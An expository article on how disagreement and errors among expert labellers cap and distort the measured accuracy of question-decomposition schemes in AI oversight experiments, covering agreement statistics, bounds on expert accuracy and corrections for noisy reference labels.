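# Expert Disagreement as a Limit on Measured Accuracy in Oversight Experiments

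## How decomposition experiments are scored against expert answers

Oversight experiments test whether people, given some procedure or help, can reach or recognise correct answers to questions too hard for them alone. One procedure is to break the hard question into smaller ones, answer each separately, and combine the answers. To measure how well this works, researchers need to know the correct answer to the hard question. Often nobody has a record of it, so they ask experts. But experts disagree with one another, so some of their answers are wrong or arbitrary, and a correct answer reached by the procedure can be marked wrong.

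In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) give a small example of a program being marked wrong because of a questionable label. Their program checks a factual claim by turning it into search queries, putting detailed questions to each document it retrieves, and combining the results into a verdict. They ran it on ExpertQA, a dataset of language-model answers in which annotators have marked individual sentences as correct or incorrect. One sentence defined an in-memory database as one that sits entirely in an application's memory and does not save data to disk. The dataset labelled this sentence "correct", but the program judged it "incorrect" because many such databases do write snapshots or logs to disk. The usual scoring counts that verdict as an error. When Huang and colleagues had the sentence annotated again, the new label was also "incorrect", because the definition was too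 absolute.

### What a scheme does and who marks it

A decomposition scheme splits a question into sub-questions, gets a separate answer to each, and combines the answers. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) describes a version for language models. The model writes a list of sub-questions and answers each one in a fresh context that contains neither the original question nor the other sub-questions. It can add to the list as answers come in. It then uses all the sub-questions and their answers to answer the original question. In a 2020 experiment on film reviews, the research organisation Ought instead had people judge single steps of an argument without seeing the other steps. A claim about a review counted as true only if every step passed.

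Researchers are interested in these schemes because people may be unable to check the work of future AI systems directly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses decomposition as one way to train such systems, because people may be able to supervise the parts of a task when they cannot supervise the whole. An oversight experiment tests the idea with judges who know less than someone else involved. In the set-up described in Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), the judge has to pick the honest one of two conflicting expert answers without ever reading the whole text at issue.

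Someone then has to score the judge's answer. This is easy for what Bowkis and colleagues call crisp tasks, such as deciding whether a proof is valid, because experts reliably agree on the answer. Some answers can also be checked against recorded outcomes. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a surgical risk calculator built on data from 1,414,006 patients. The data show which patients died or had a complication, so anyone can compare each prediction with what happened. The paper also discusses a study of eye disease, where retinal photographs came with no such record and the correct label was the majority decision of at least seven ophthalmologists.

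Most questions that people would want to decompose are more like the retina example than the operation. No instrument measures the quality of a product, and specialists are best placed to judge whether a study's evidence supports its claim. A forecast for 2035 can eventually be checked against the outcome, but an experiment that ends next month cannot wait for it, so experts rate the forecast on what they know now.

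### Measured accuracy and true accuracy

The panel is the group of experts whose answers supply the labels. The reference label is the answer experimenters treat as correct when scoring a scheme. The true answer, if there is one, is the answer that is actually correct, whether or not anyone has observed it. For the database sentence, the reference label was "correct" but the true answer was "incorrect".

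This gives two accuracies. Write $\hat{y}_i$ for the scheme's answer to item $i$, $y_i$ for the reference label, $y_i^*$ for the true answer and $N$ for the number of items. Then

$$m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i], \qquad a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i^*],$$

where the bold 1 counts one for a match and zero otherwise. The first, $m$, is measured accuracy, the share of items on which the scheme matches the reference label. The second, $a$, is true accuracy, the share on which it gives the true answer. Experiments report $m$, and readers mostly want $a$. Huang and colleagues, who write the standard score in the first form, object that it silently treats a human label from a single pass as if it were the true one.

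Expert accuracy, $q$, is the share of items on which a single expert gives the true answer, and reference accuracy, $r$, is the share on which the reference label is the true answer. If $r$ were 100%, $m$ and $a$ would be equal. When $r$ is lower, label errors can raise or lower $m$. A scheme that answers correctly where the label is wrong is marked wrong. If the item is yes-or-no, a scheme that answers incorrectly where the label is wrong is marked correct, because only one wrong answer is possible.

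### Why experts disagree

Some questions have one correct answer, and an expert who gives a different one has made a mistake. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of whether an AI-written medical note includes the doctor's instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. Such mistakes can be common among specialists. Huang and colleagues hid claims with known answers among those they gave to PhD-level experts, who each worked in a field where they had published. Most of the hidden claims were real sentences that the researchers had altered to include an error. Unaided, the experts judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. When they were later shown the hidden claims and how the researchers had made them, they accepted the intended answer for 99.3%, so hardly any of the shortfall came from differences of opinion.

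Other questions are worded so that two answers fit. One of the disputed claims in the same work was that "Lawson was first established in 1975". The Japanese company Lawson, Inc. does date from 1975, but the brand goes back to an American dairy store of 1939. Two careful experts who knew both facts could still disagree about this claim. Ought had the same problem with its own labels. Its scheme rejected twelve claims that an expert had marked as true, but the truth of five of them turned out to be ambiguous.

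Some larger-scale evidence indicates that wording matters. In the HealthBench dataset, physicians judge whether a language model's answer to a health question meets written criteria, and they split on 22.5% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, compared prompts that other physicians had sorted by type of uncertainty. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of a split by 2.55, relative to prompts with no uncertainty, while genuine medical ambiguity had no effect (1.01). This suggests that people often disagree because they read the question differently, and less often because medicine has no settled answer. The support is thin, though, because even missing context and ambiguous phrasing account for only about 3% of the variance, and none of the other features that Borgohain and Mariathas tried explained much more.

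The answers to other questions depend on values or taste. Huang and colleagues reclassified the claim "China's Olympic success has been remarkable since 1980s" as unverifiable, because medal counts can't settle what is remarkable. Whether a medical note is complete *enough* is also a matter of judgment, and Abou Mrad and colleagues regard disagreement among clinicians about it as information to keep. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) argues that certified mental health experts can work from different clinical philosophies, each coherent in itself. Better instructions to raters may reduce measurement error, but averaging ratings based on different philosophies does not establish a correct answer.

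"True accuracy" has a clear meaning only when a question has one answer. Experimenters can often rewrite an ambiguous question so that it does, as with the claim "Lawson, Inc. was established in Japan in 1975," but they cannot do this for matters of taste. If a scheme matches the panel on 85% of those, the figure measures agreement with the panel's taste, and there is no hidden $a$ for it to over- or understate. Forecasts of definite events have one answer, even though an expert who turns out wrong may have reasoned well. Product quality involves both fact and taste, so a panel that gives a kettle one overall rating combines whether it leaks with whether it is handsome.

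A split vote looks the same whatever caused it. The 22.5% for HealthBench combines all three sources of disagreement, as do the agreement statistics that most experiments publish. To separate them, someone has to read the disputed items one at a time.

### Percent agreement and kappa

Suppose three experts independently answer the same 200 yes-or-no claims, each with one true answer, and any two of the experts agree on 80% of the claims. This percentage is the panel's pairwise agreement, $A$. The experts must then be unanimous on 140 claims and split two to one on the other 60. All three pairs of experts agree on a unanimous claim and only one pair agrees on a split claim, so the number of matching pairs of answers is 3 × 140 + 60 = 480, which is 80% of the 600 pairs.

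Raw percent agreement flatters a panel, since two people tossing coins would agree on half the claims. Cohen's kappa, for two raters, corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $P_o$ with the agreement $P_e$ that chance would produce if each rater kept the same overall proportions of yes and no:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Let two of the three experts answer as follows.

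| | Expert 2: yes | Expert 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1: yes | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Expert 1: no | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The two raters agree on 160 of 200 claims, so observed agreement is $P_o$ = 0.80. Each says yes half the time, so by chance both would say yes on a quarter of the claims and no on another quarter, which makes chance agreement $P_e$ = 0.50. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

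Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. $P_o$ becomes the average share of agreeing pairs per item, and $P_e$ is calculated from the overall proportions of yes and no across all raters' answers. If the third expert also says yes half the time, Fleiss' kappa also comes to 0.60. Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement instead. To calculate it, researchers divide the disagreement they find among the raters by the amount that chance alone would produce, and subtract the result from 1. Alpha can handle items that some experts skipped, and on a rating scale it can count a small difference between ratings as less disagreement than a large one. These coefficients measure inter-rater reliability, which is how consistently different experts label the same items. James (2026) surveys them in *Counting on Consensus* and notes that the usual verbal grades ("moderate", "substantial")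 have no universally accepted cut-offs.

### What rare answers do to kappa

Even when agreement stays at 80%, kappa depends on how often the experts say yes. If both say yes to 155 claims, both say no to 5, and they split on the remaining 40, 20 in each direction, each expert says yes 87.5% of the time. Chance agreement then rises to 0.78, and kappa falls from 0.60 to 0.09. Real figures fall between these two kappas. When Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify the HealthBench criteria, agreement was also 80%, but one category dominated, so chance agreement was 0.65 and Fleiss' kappa was 0.43.

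The clearest data on this come from *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026). For each of five languages, three professional annotators marked whether each of 100 test questions was culturally sensitive, meaning roughly that it depends on knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. The paper reports both kappa and Gwet's AC1, which calculates chance agreement differently.

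| Language | Questions the majority called sensitive | Unanimous | Pairwise agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 97 | 84% | .89 | .25 | .88 |
| Estonian | 22 | 91% | .94 | .83 | .91 |
| Lithuanian | 66 | 80% | .87 | .72 | .75 |
| Norwegian | 75 | 65% | .77 | .44 | .60 |
| Swedish | 59 | 83% | .89 | .77 | .78 |

Danish and Swedish annotators agreed equally often, but kappa is .25 for the Danish group and .77 for the Swedish group. The Danish questions came from citizenship and residence tests, so nearly all of them were about Denmark, and 277 of the 300 ratings were "sensitive". Raters who choose one label 92% of the time would agree on 86% of items by chance, and the Danish annotators agreed on 89%, which is barely more. AC1 calculates chance agreement for two categories as $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of one label. For the Danish ratings, that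 is 14%, which gives an AC1 of .88.

The counts give a reason not to dismiss the low kappa as an artefact and use the AC1 instead. They imply that 18 Danish questions received at least one "not sensitive" rating, that all three annotators gave that rating to only two of them, and that only one annotator gave it to 15 of them. The annotators therefore agreed well about the ordinary questions and poorly about the exceptions. If an experiment is about the exceptions, the low kappa is the more useful warning, although there are so few exceptions that it is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from −.05 to .51.

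The same problem arises when researchers compare a scheme, or an AI judge, with the panel. Abou Mrad and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a judge reviews 100 medical notes, misses five unsafe ones and raises five false alarms, so it agrees with the clinicians on the other 90. The judge would have caught 45 unsafe notes if the set contained 50, but none if it contained only five.

Choosing another coefficient does not always help. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) describes a dataset in which annotators labelled sub-claims as true, false or unverified. Because the labels were unbalanced, the paper reports agreement as Bennett's S, which was .81. But S assumes that all labels are equally likely, and James counts its neglect of imbalance as a weakness. With three labels, S is only a rescaling of percent agreement, and .81 corresponds to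 raw agreement of 87%. Reporting the raw agreement, the count of each label and at least one chance-corrected figure together is more useful to readers.

These coefficients measure how much the experts agree, not whether they are right. James makes the general point that consistency does not establish validity. The three experts split on 60 of the 200 claims, so at least one of them is wrong on each of those. On the other 140, they may all be right or may all have made the same mistake, and kappa, alpha and AC1 would have the same values in either case.

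## What agreement between experts reveals about their accuracy

In the running example, either one or two of the three experts gave the true answer on each of the 60 split claims. Without further assumptions, the votes are compatible with any average accuracy from 10% to 90%. The average is 90% if the experts were right on all 140 unanimous claims and the majority was right on every split claim, which makes 540 true answers out of 600. It is 10% if they were wrong on every unanimous claim and only the lone dissenter was right on each split claim, which makes 60 true answers.

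The upper end of this range holds however many answers the experts can choose from. When two experts disagree, at most one of them is right, so their average accuracy cannot exceed (1 + *A*)/2. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) stresses that disagreement rules out some levels of accuracy, but complete agreement rules out none. One of the paper's examples is MT-Bench, a dataset of about 5,000 expert judgments comparing language models' answers, in which the experts agree about 80% of the time. Corrada-Emmanuel proposes that anyone who builds an answer key from disagreeing experts should also report the levels of accuracy that the disagreements allow.

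A range of 10% to 90% is not much use to an experimenter. Narrowing it requires an assumption about how the experts' errors are related.

### If experts err independently

The simplest assumption is that every expert has the same accuracy $q$ on every claim, and that one expert's error on a claim makes another's no more or less likely. Two experts then agree on a yes-or-no claim if both are right, with probability $q^2$, or if both are wrong, with probability $(1-q)^2$. So

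$$A = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

For $A$ = .80 the square root is .775, and $q$ is about .887. Each expert is wrong on roughly 11% of the claims.

Taking the negative square root gives the equation a second solution, $q$ = .113. If all three experts reversed every answer, they would agree just as often, so agreement cannot distinguish a good panel from one that gives the opposite answers. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) excludes the lower solution by assuming that every judge does better than chance. This assumption is usually safe for experts, but a set made up mostly of trick questions could violate it.

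With $k$ possible answers, two experts who are both wrong agree only if they pick the same wrong answer. If errors fall evenly on the $k-1$ wrong options, this happens with probability $1/(k-1)$, which gives

$$A = q^2 + \frac{(1-q)^2}{k-1}, \qquad q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{(k-1)(kA-1)}}{k}.$$

At 80% agreement, the number of options hardly matters. Accuracy is .891 with three options and .892 with four, and it approaches √.80 = .894 as the number of options grows. If everyone who errs picks the same tempting wrong option, the yes-or-no formula applies again. At 50% agreement, the number of options matters much more: yes-or-no experts could be guessing at random, while experts with four options would have an accuracy of .683. The second solution also disappears once $A$ exceeds $1/(k-1)$. For example, experts who were always wrong on four-option questions would spread their answers over three wrong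 options and agree only a third of the time.

Experts are rarely equally accurate, but assuming that they are can still give a good estimate of their average accuracy. For yes-or-no items with independent errors, the agreement rate $A_{12}$ between experts with accuracies $q_1$ and $q_2$ satisfies $2A_{12} - 1 = (2q_1 - 1)(2q_2 - 1)$. Three experts give three such equations in three unknowns, which Platanios and colleagues solve exactly. Suppose that the pairs in the running example agreed on 172, 160 and 148 of the 200 claims, so that average agreement was still 80%. The three accuracies would then be .974, .879 and .816, with an average of .890, almost the same as before.

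### If some claims mislead everyone

The assumption that experts err independently matters much more. Suppose all three experts give the same wrong answer to 20 of the 200 claims, perhaps because they learned the subject from the same outdated textbook, and err independently on the other 180. For a pair to agree on 160 claims overall, it must agree on 140 of those 180, or 77.8%. By the formula, each expert is then 87.3% accurate on the 180 claims. Since they get the other 20 wrong, their overall accuracy is .9 × 87.3%, or about 78.5%. The same 80% agreement is therefore consistent with an accuracy of 88.7% if all errors are independent and 78.5% if the experts share these 20 errors.

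The share of unanimous claims cannot distinguish independent errors from shared ones. With independent errors, all three experts are right on 69.9% of claims and all three are wrong on 0.1%, so they are unanimous on 70%. With shared errors, they are unanimous on the 20 misleading claims and on two thirds of the other 180, which makes 140 claims, or 70%. The two shares must match because, with three experts and two answers, the unanimous share is always $(3A-1)/2$, where $A$ is the average agreement between pairs of experts. The experts' individual votes do not distinguish the two cases either if the true answer is "yes" for half of the misleading claims and half of the others. Each of the two unanimous voting patterns then has an expected frequency of 35% in both cases, and each of the six split patterns has an expected frequency of 5%.

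The table gives expected values for different numbers of misleading claims, with 80% agreement in every case. The cases differ in how many of the 140 unanimous answers are wrong, which nobody can tell from the votes.

| Claims that mislead all three experts | Expert accuracy | Unanimous answers that are wrong (of 140) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88.7% | 0.3 |
| 5% | 83.6% | 10.3 |
| 10% | 78.5% | 20.4 |
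| 20% | 68.3% | 40.5 |

Each additional percentage point of shared error lowers expert accuracy by about one point, and a majority vote of the three experts suffers too.

Medical statisticians have the same problem when they assess diagnostic tests for a disease that no available test can diagnose with certainty. They often use latent class models, which treat each patient's true condition as unobserved and estimate how common the disease is, along with each test's sensitivity (the share of ill people it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). Three tests produce eight patterns of results, which give seven independent frequencies. A model that assumes the tests err independently has seven unknowns, so no frequencies are left to check that assumption. Adding a fourth test leaves six frequencies to check it.

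The extra information is hard to use. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 504,000 datasets with four tests, two of which had correlated results among ill patients. They fitted the independence model to each dataset and applied three standard checks. The checks detected some misfit in 65% to 74% of datasets, but identified the correlated pair in only 10% to 12% and flagged an unrelated pair in 50% to 65%. The model also overstated the sensitivity of the correlated tests, by a median of 9 percentage points and sometimes by 40. By analogy, adding a fourth expert may let a researcher detect that some experts' errors are related without showing which experts they are. Adding the dependence to the model introduces more unknowns, which can leave too little information in the data for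 a unique estimate, as Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) point out in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*.

Platanios and colleagues address this by choosing, from the infinitely many solutions that fit the observed agreement, the one with the least dependence between errors. They tested the method on programs that sort noun phrases into categories such as "river" or "fruit". The programs used different evidence, such as spelling or the surrounding words, and their designers had tried to make their errors independent. Even so, the rate at which two programs erred together differed from the rate expected under independence by, on average, about eight times the expected rate. The method estimated the error rates of four programs to within half a percentage point on average, whereas the exact formula for independent errors, applied to three of them, was off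 by 2.8 points. However, the method would not correct the estimate in the running example. Independent errors fit those votes perfectly, so it would return 88.7% even if the true figure were 78.5%.

### An upper limit on average accuracy

A weaker assumption is enough for an upper limit. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) assumes only that the experts' correctness is positively correlated, meaning that an expert is at least as likely to be right on an item when a colleague is right as on items in general. Independent errors satisfy this condition with equality, and the shared errors above also satisfy it. For $K$ experts with accuracies $q_1, \dots, q_K$ and average accuracy $\bar{q}$, the proof has four steps.

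1. Experts $i$ and $j$ can agree when $j$ is right or when $j$ is wrong. Leaving out the agreements in which $j$ is wrong can only lower the total, so $A_{ij}$ is at least the probability that they agree and $j$ is right.
2. If $j$ is right, agreeing with $j$ means being right. That probability is therefore $q_j$ times the probability that $i$ is right given that $j$ is.
3. By the assumption, the probability that $i$ is right given that $j$ is right is at least $q_i$. Hence $A_{ij} \ge q_i q_j$.
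4. The average of $q_i q_j$ over all $K^2$ ordered pairs, including each expert paired with themselves, is $\bar{q}^2$. An expert always agrees with themselves, so $A_{ii} = 1$, which is at least $q_i^2$. Averaging both sides and taking the square root gives

$$\bar{q} \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} A_{ij}}.$$

Three experts form nine ordered pairs. Three of these pair an expert with themselves and have agreement 1, and the other six have agreement .80. The average is .867, and the bound is its square root, about .931. Much of that average comes from the self-pairs, so Xu and colleagues also define an approximate bound that leaves them out. For the running example, it is √.80, or .894.

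The approximate bound holds exactly if the experts are equally accurate, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose one expert is always right and the other is right 64% of the time. They agree on 64% of the items, so the approximate bound is .80, but their average accuracy is .82.

By contrast, the strict bound is too loose when a panel is small. At .931, it is looser than the .90 bound from simple counting, which assumes nothing about correlation. At 80% agreement, a panel would need more than 20 members for the strict bound to drop below .90. The datasets that Xu and colleagues analyse show the same thing. For SST, annotators rated the sentiment of sentences in two or five classes, and for SNLI, they sorted pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other. The agreement figures below come from squaring the published approximate bounds.

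| Dataset | Annotators per item | Pairwise agreement | Counting bound, (1 + *A*)/2 | Strict bound | Approximate bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, five classes | 3 | 44% | .718 | .790 | .660 |
| SST, two classes | 3 | 88% | .941 | .960 | .939 |
| SNLI, three classes | 5 | 77% | .886 | .904 | .879 |

In all three cases, counting gives a lower ceiling than the strict bound does. The approximate bound is even lower, and Xu and colleagues use it when they compare annotators with a lower bound on a model's accuracy.

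Yes-or-no items allow a slightly tighter upper bound on accuracy. If two experts tend to be right together, they also tend to be wrong together, so $A$ is at least $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. For equally accurate experts who do better than chance, the .887 from the independence formula is then the highest possible accuracy, and any positive correlation between their errors means their accuracy is lower. Quoting .887 as an estimate therefore assumes that their errors are independent.

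Whether experts' correctness is positively correlated depends on the panel. Xu and colleagues checked this on two tasks with known answers. Ten crowd workers named the most common colour or shape in each of 100 images. Workers were right about the colour 83.6% of the time overall and 85.0% of the time when another given worker was right. For shape, the figures were 54.2% and 58.6%. These differences are small, and the tasks were simple. A panel of specialists from different fields might behave differently, since each could know things the others don't. If the three experts in the running example each erred on a different 20 claims, they would still have 60 splits, but their accuracy would be 90%, which is above the approximate bound.

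Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a few true labels where possible to test their assumptions. These labels would also help to distinguish an expert accuracy of 88.7% from one of 78.5%. The two figures are about ten percentage points apart, and one expert's score on 100 claims with known answers has a standard error of only three to four points. But this test requires experts to err as often on the claims with known answers as on the rest, and they probably err less often on claims whose answers are easy to establish.

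### Errors among the answers experts agree on

Some researchers drop disputed items and score only the ones on which their annotators agree. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) estimates how much noise remains in the agreed items. In its model, every item is easy or hard. Annotators always agree on easy items, but on hard ones each annotator in effect flips a coin. Some of these flips match, so some hard items end up among the agreed ones.

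Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's main example has two annotators who agree on 900 of 1,000 items, for a kappa of .80. If annotators guess on hard items as if flipping a coin, they will agree on about half of them by chance. The 100 disagreements therefore suggest about 100 more hard items among the 900 agreed ones, or 11%. Allowing for chance variation, the share is no more than 13.8% with 95% confidence. To keep it within 5% at the same confidence, the annotators could disagree on only 33 of the 1,000 items.

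Additional annotators help because several people guessing at random on a hard item rarely all choose the same label. If 800 of the 1,000 items are easy, three annotators would probably agree on about 850, of which at most 7.7% would be noise. If five annotators all agree on 660 items, at most 5% of those would be noise, even though kappa is only about .64. A larger panel can therefore supply cleaner labels despite a lower kappa, provided that the researchers keep only the unanimous items.

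Noise here means an arbitrary label, which is still right half the time on a yes-or-no item with a true answer. This model can also explain the votes in the running example. Three arbitrary labels split three quarters of the time, so 60 splits imply 80 hard claims, 20 of which came out unanimous. If the experts are right on the 120 easy claims and on half of their answers to the hard ones, their accuracy is 80%. Uncertainty about the same claims is therefore enough to put their accuracy nearly nine points below the 88.7%, even if nothing misled them.

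Beigman Klebanov and Beigman call the model a simplification, since items can have more than two degrees of difficulty and annotators can make mistakes on easy ones. For estimating accuracy, a bigger limitation is that the model leaves out items that every annotator gets confidently wrong. Adding annotators makes it less likely that their guesses all match by chance, but it doesn't help when a claim misleads all of them.

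To find such items, researchers need true answers that don't come from the experts' votes. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues, 2026) used a large set of magnified photographs of skin lesions, most of which had such answers. The researchers trained five types of neural network to choose among eight diagnoses and tested them on images held out of training. All five types got the same 823 images wrong. When the researchers randomly shuffled each network's errors among the images 100,000 times, the five networks usually had between 0 and 3 errors in common.

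Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then independently diagnosed 190 of these difficult images and 80 control images that every network had classified correctly. They did not see the labels. The most experienced of them assessed the images a second time to reduce ties.

| | Difficult images | Control images |
|---|---|---|
| Majority diagnosis matched the label | 45 of 152 (29.6%) | 49 of 74 (66.2%) |
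| Cohen's kappa between dermatologists and labels | .08 | .61 |
| Fleiss' kappa among dermatologists | .275 | .456 |

The totals are smaller than the numbers of images because Cino and colleagues left out images without a clear majority diagnosis. Incorrect labels probably do not explain the result. Of the 254 difficult images whose label source the researchers could trace, 245 had diagnoses confirmed by examining tissue under a microscope. Poor photographs explain part of the result, since the dermatologists found 18 of the 270 images too blurred or otherwise inadequate to diagnose, and such images were more common in the difficult group.

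The dermatologists agreed less on the difficult images, so low agreement was a warning of low accuracy, but a weak one. Their agreement with one another remained well above chance, while their agreement with the labels almost disappeared. The contrast is also larger than it would be in an ordinary sample, because the study included only images that the networks had either all misclassified or all classified correctly. With eight possible diagnoses, experts and networks can also both be wrong about an image without making the same mistake.

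Some of the dermatologists' errors did lean toward melanoma. The majority diagnosis was melanoma for ten of 22 difficult images of benign keratosis, a harmless growth, and was correct for only one. Cino and colleagues think doctors diagnose malignant disease more readily because missing a melanoma is so dangerous. A larger panel of equally cautious dermatologists would probably make many of the same mistakes.

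## How wrong reference labels limit a scheme's measured accuracy

The effect of label errors on a scheme's score depends on reference accuracy, $r$ (the share of labels that are right), and on whether the scheme tends to err on the same items as the panel. It might do so if it had learned the dermatologists' caution about melanoma.

### Capped and compressed scores

Suppose the items are yes-or-no and the scheme's errors are independent of the label errors, so that a wrong label is just as likely when the scheme is right as when it is wrong. The scheme matches the label if both give the true answer, which has probability $ar$. It also matches if both are wrong, which has probability $(1-a)(1-r)$. Measured accuracy is therefore

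$$m = ar + (1-a)(1-r) = (1-r) + (2r-1)\,a.$$

A perfect scheme ($a$ = 1) scores $r$, so the accuracy of the reference labels caps the measured score. Label errors also shrink the differences between schemes, because the measured gap is the true gap times $2r-1$. With $r$ = .90, that factor is .80. A scheme with a true accuracy of 95% then scores 86%, and one with a true accuracy of 85% scores 78%, so a ten-point gap becomes eight points.

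| Reference accuracy | Score of a perfect scheme | Score of a 95% scheme | Score of an 85% scheme | Measured gap | Items needed to detect the gap, relative to perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 95% | 85% | 10 points | 1 |
| 90% | 90% | 86% | 78% | 8 points | 1.6 |
| 80% | 80% | 77% | 71% | 6 points | 2.9 |
| 70% | 70% | 68% | 64% | 4 points | 6.6 |

The number of items needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, and 1/.80² is about 1.6. The last column assumes that both schemes answer the same items and err independently of each other. If they answer different items, each score has its own random share of label errors, and an experimenter with $r$ = .90 needs about 2.6 times as many items.

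With $k$ possible answers, a scheme and a label that are both wrong may still differ. If wrong answers fall evenly on the $k-1$ wrong options, then

$$m = ar + \frac{(1-a)(1-r)}{k-1}.$$

A perfect scheme still scores $r$. With four options and $r$ = .90, the 95% and 85% schemes score 85.7% and 77.0%, a slightly wider gap than for yes-or-no items. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) covers the general case, using a full table of how often a classifier gives each answer for each true class. It assumes that the label depends on the item only through its true class.

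An experimenter who knows $r$ can solve the yes-or-no formula for true accuracy:

$$a = \frac{m-(1-r)}{2r-1}.$$

A score of 86% with $r$ = .90 then becomes an estimate of 95%. Medical statisticians correct the results of diagnostic tests in a similar way. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* describes three such methods. All three require the reference test's accuracy to be known and its errors to be independent of the new test's.

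The correction is sensitive to $r$, which experimenters rarely know well. If $r$ were .95, the same score of 86% would imply a true accuracy of 90%. If $r$ were .85, it would imply slightly more than 100%, which is impossible and suggests the errors are not independent.

Dividing by $2r-1$ also magnifies sampling error. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, calculate how many noisily labelled items are worth one perfectly labelled item and find that the number can be surprisingly low. With $r$ = .90, the formulas above give about four noisily labelled items for a 95% accurate scheme and about two for an 85% accurate one. Buying many cheap labels can therefore be better value than a few excellent ones, as long as the errors are independent.

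### What holds when errors are related

A weaker result holds however the errors are related. On an item with a correct label, the scheme earns a mark exactly when it gives the true answer. Measured and true accuracy can differ only because of items with wrong labels, and these make up a share $1-r$ of the total. So

$$|m-a| \le 1-r.$$

A score of 86% with $r$ = .90 is then compatible with any true accuracy from 76% to 96%. True accuracy is 96% if the scheme answered every item with a wrong label correctly and was marked wrong each time, and 76% if it repeated the panel's mistake on all of those items and was marked correct. The estimate of 95% is near the top of the range because an accurate scheme that errs independently seldom repeats a wrong label. Lam and Stork also derive upper and lower bounds that apply when errors are related. Adding more items of the same kind does not narrow the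 range.

*Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) discusses how wrong labels affect the evaluation of email filters, which can be more accurate than the people who label the email. If 6% of labels are wrong, a filter that errs on 0.5% of messages can have a measured error rate anywhere from 5.5% to 6.5%. For a filter that errs on 1%, the range is 5% to 7%, so the worse filter may appear more accurate.

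Cormack and Kołcz ranked 17 filters on 80,476 messages, once using careful labels and once using labels from volunteers on the web, which differed from the careful ones on about 7% of messages. The two rankings were the same except that two pairs of neighbouring filters changed places. This is reassuring for choosing the best of several schemes, but less so for measuring how good the best one is.

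Shared errors can make a score too high. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which one person in five has the disease. The reference test detects only half of the ill people but gives no false positives, so it is right for 90% of people overall. The new test detects 80% of ill people. If the two tests miss patients independently, comparing them gives the new test's correct sensitivity of 80%. If their results among ill people have a correlation of .4, the new test's sensitivity appears to be 96%, because the patients the reference test detects are mostly ones the new test can also detect.

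The same example shows how strict the independence assumption is. Its figures imply that the new test clears 90% of healthy people, which makes its true accuracy 88%. With $r$ = .90, the formula predicts a measured accuracy of 80.4%. Even when the two tests miss patients independently, the measured accuracy is actually 82.0%, because all the label errors fall on ill people, for whom the new test is less accurate than it is for healthy people. When the tests' misses are correlated, measured accuracy rises to 85.2%. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated similar problems for several other measures. The apparent values could be too high or too low, depending on how common the condition was and how the label errors arose.

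An experimenter could go badly wrong with the 200 claims from the running example. Suppose one of the three experts supplies all the labels, and the outdated textbook has misled all three on 20 claims, so that reference accuracy is 78.5%. One scheme gives the true answer to every claim. Another was built from the same textbook, so it gets those 20 claims wrong and the other 180 right.

| Scheme | True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Estimate if the experimenter assumes independent errors |
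|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 78.5% | 86.8% |
| Built from the same textbook | 90% | 88.5% | 99.8% |

The flawed scheme scores ten points higher than the perfect one. The correction does not help, because an experimenter who sees 80% agreement and assumes independent errors would estimate $r$ at 88.7%. The corrected figures then make the perfect scheme look mediocre and the flawed one almost perfect.

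### Ratings on a scale

When experts rate something on a scale, such as how safe a street looks, experimenters often report the correlation between the scheme's scores and the panel's ratings. Random error in the ratings weakens this correlation. Spearman's attenuation formula describes by how much:

$$c_{\text{observed}} = c_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{scheme}}\,R_{\text{panel}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation that the two sets of scores would have without random error. Each $R$ is a reliability, the share of the variation in a set of scores that does not come from random error. If we treat the scheme's scores as having no random error, their reliability is 1, and the highest correlation we can expect the scheme to reach is $\sqrt{R_{\text{panel}}}$.

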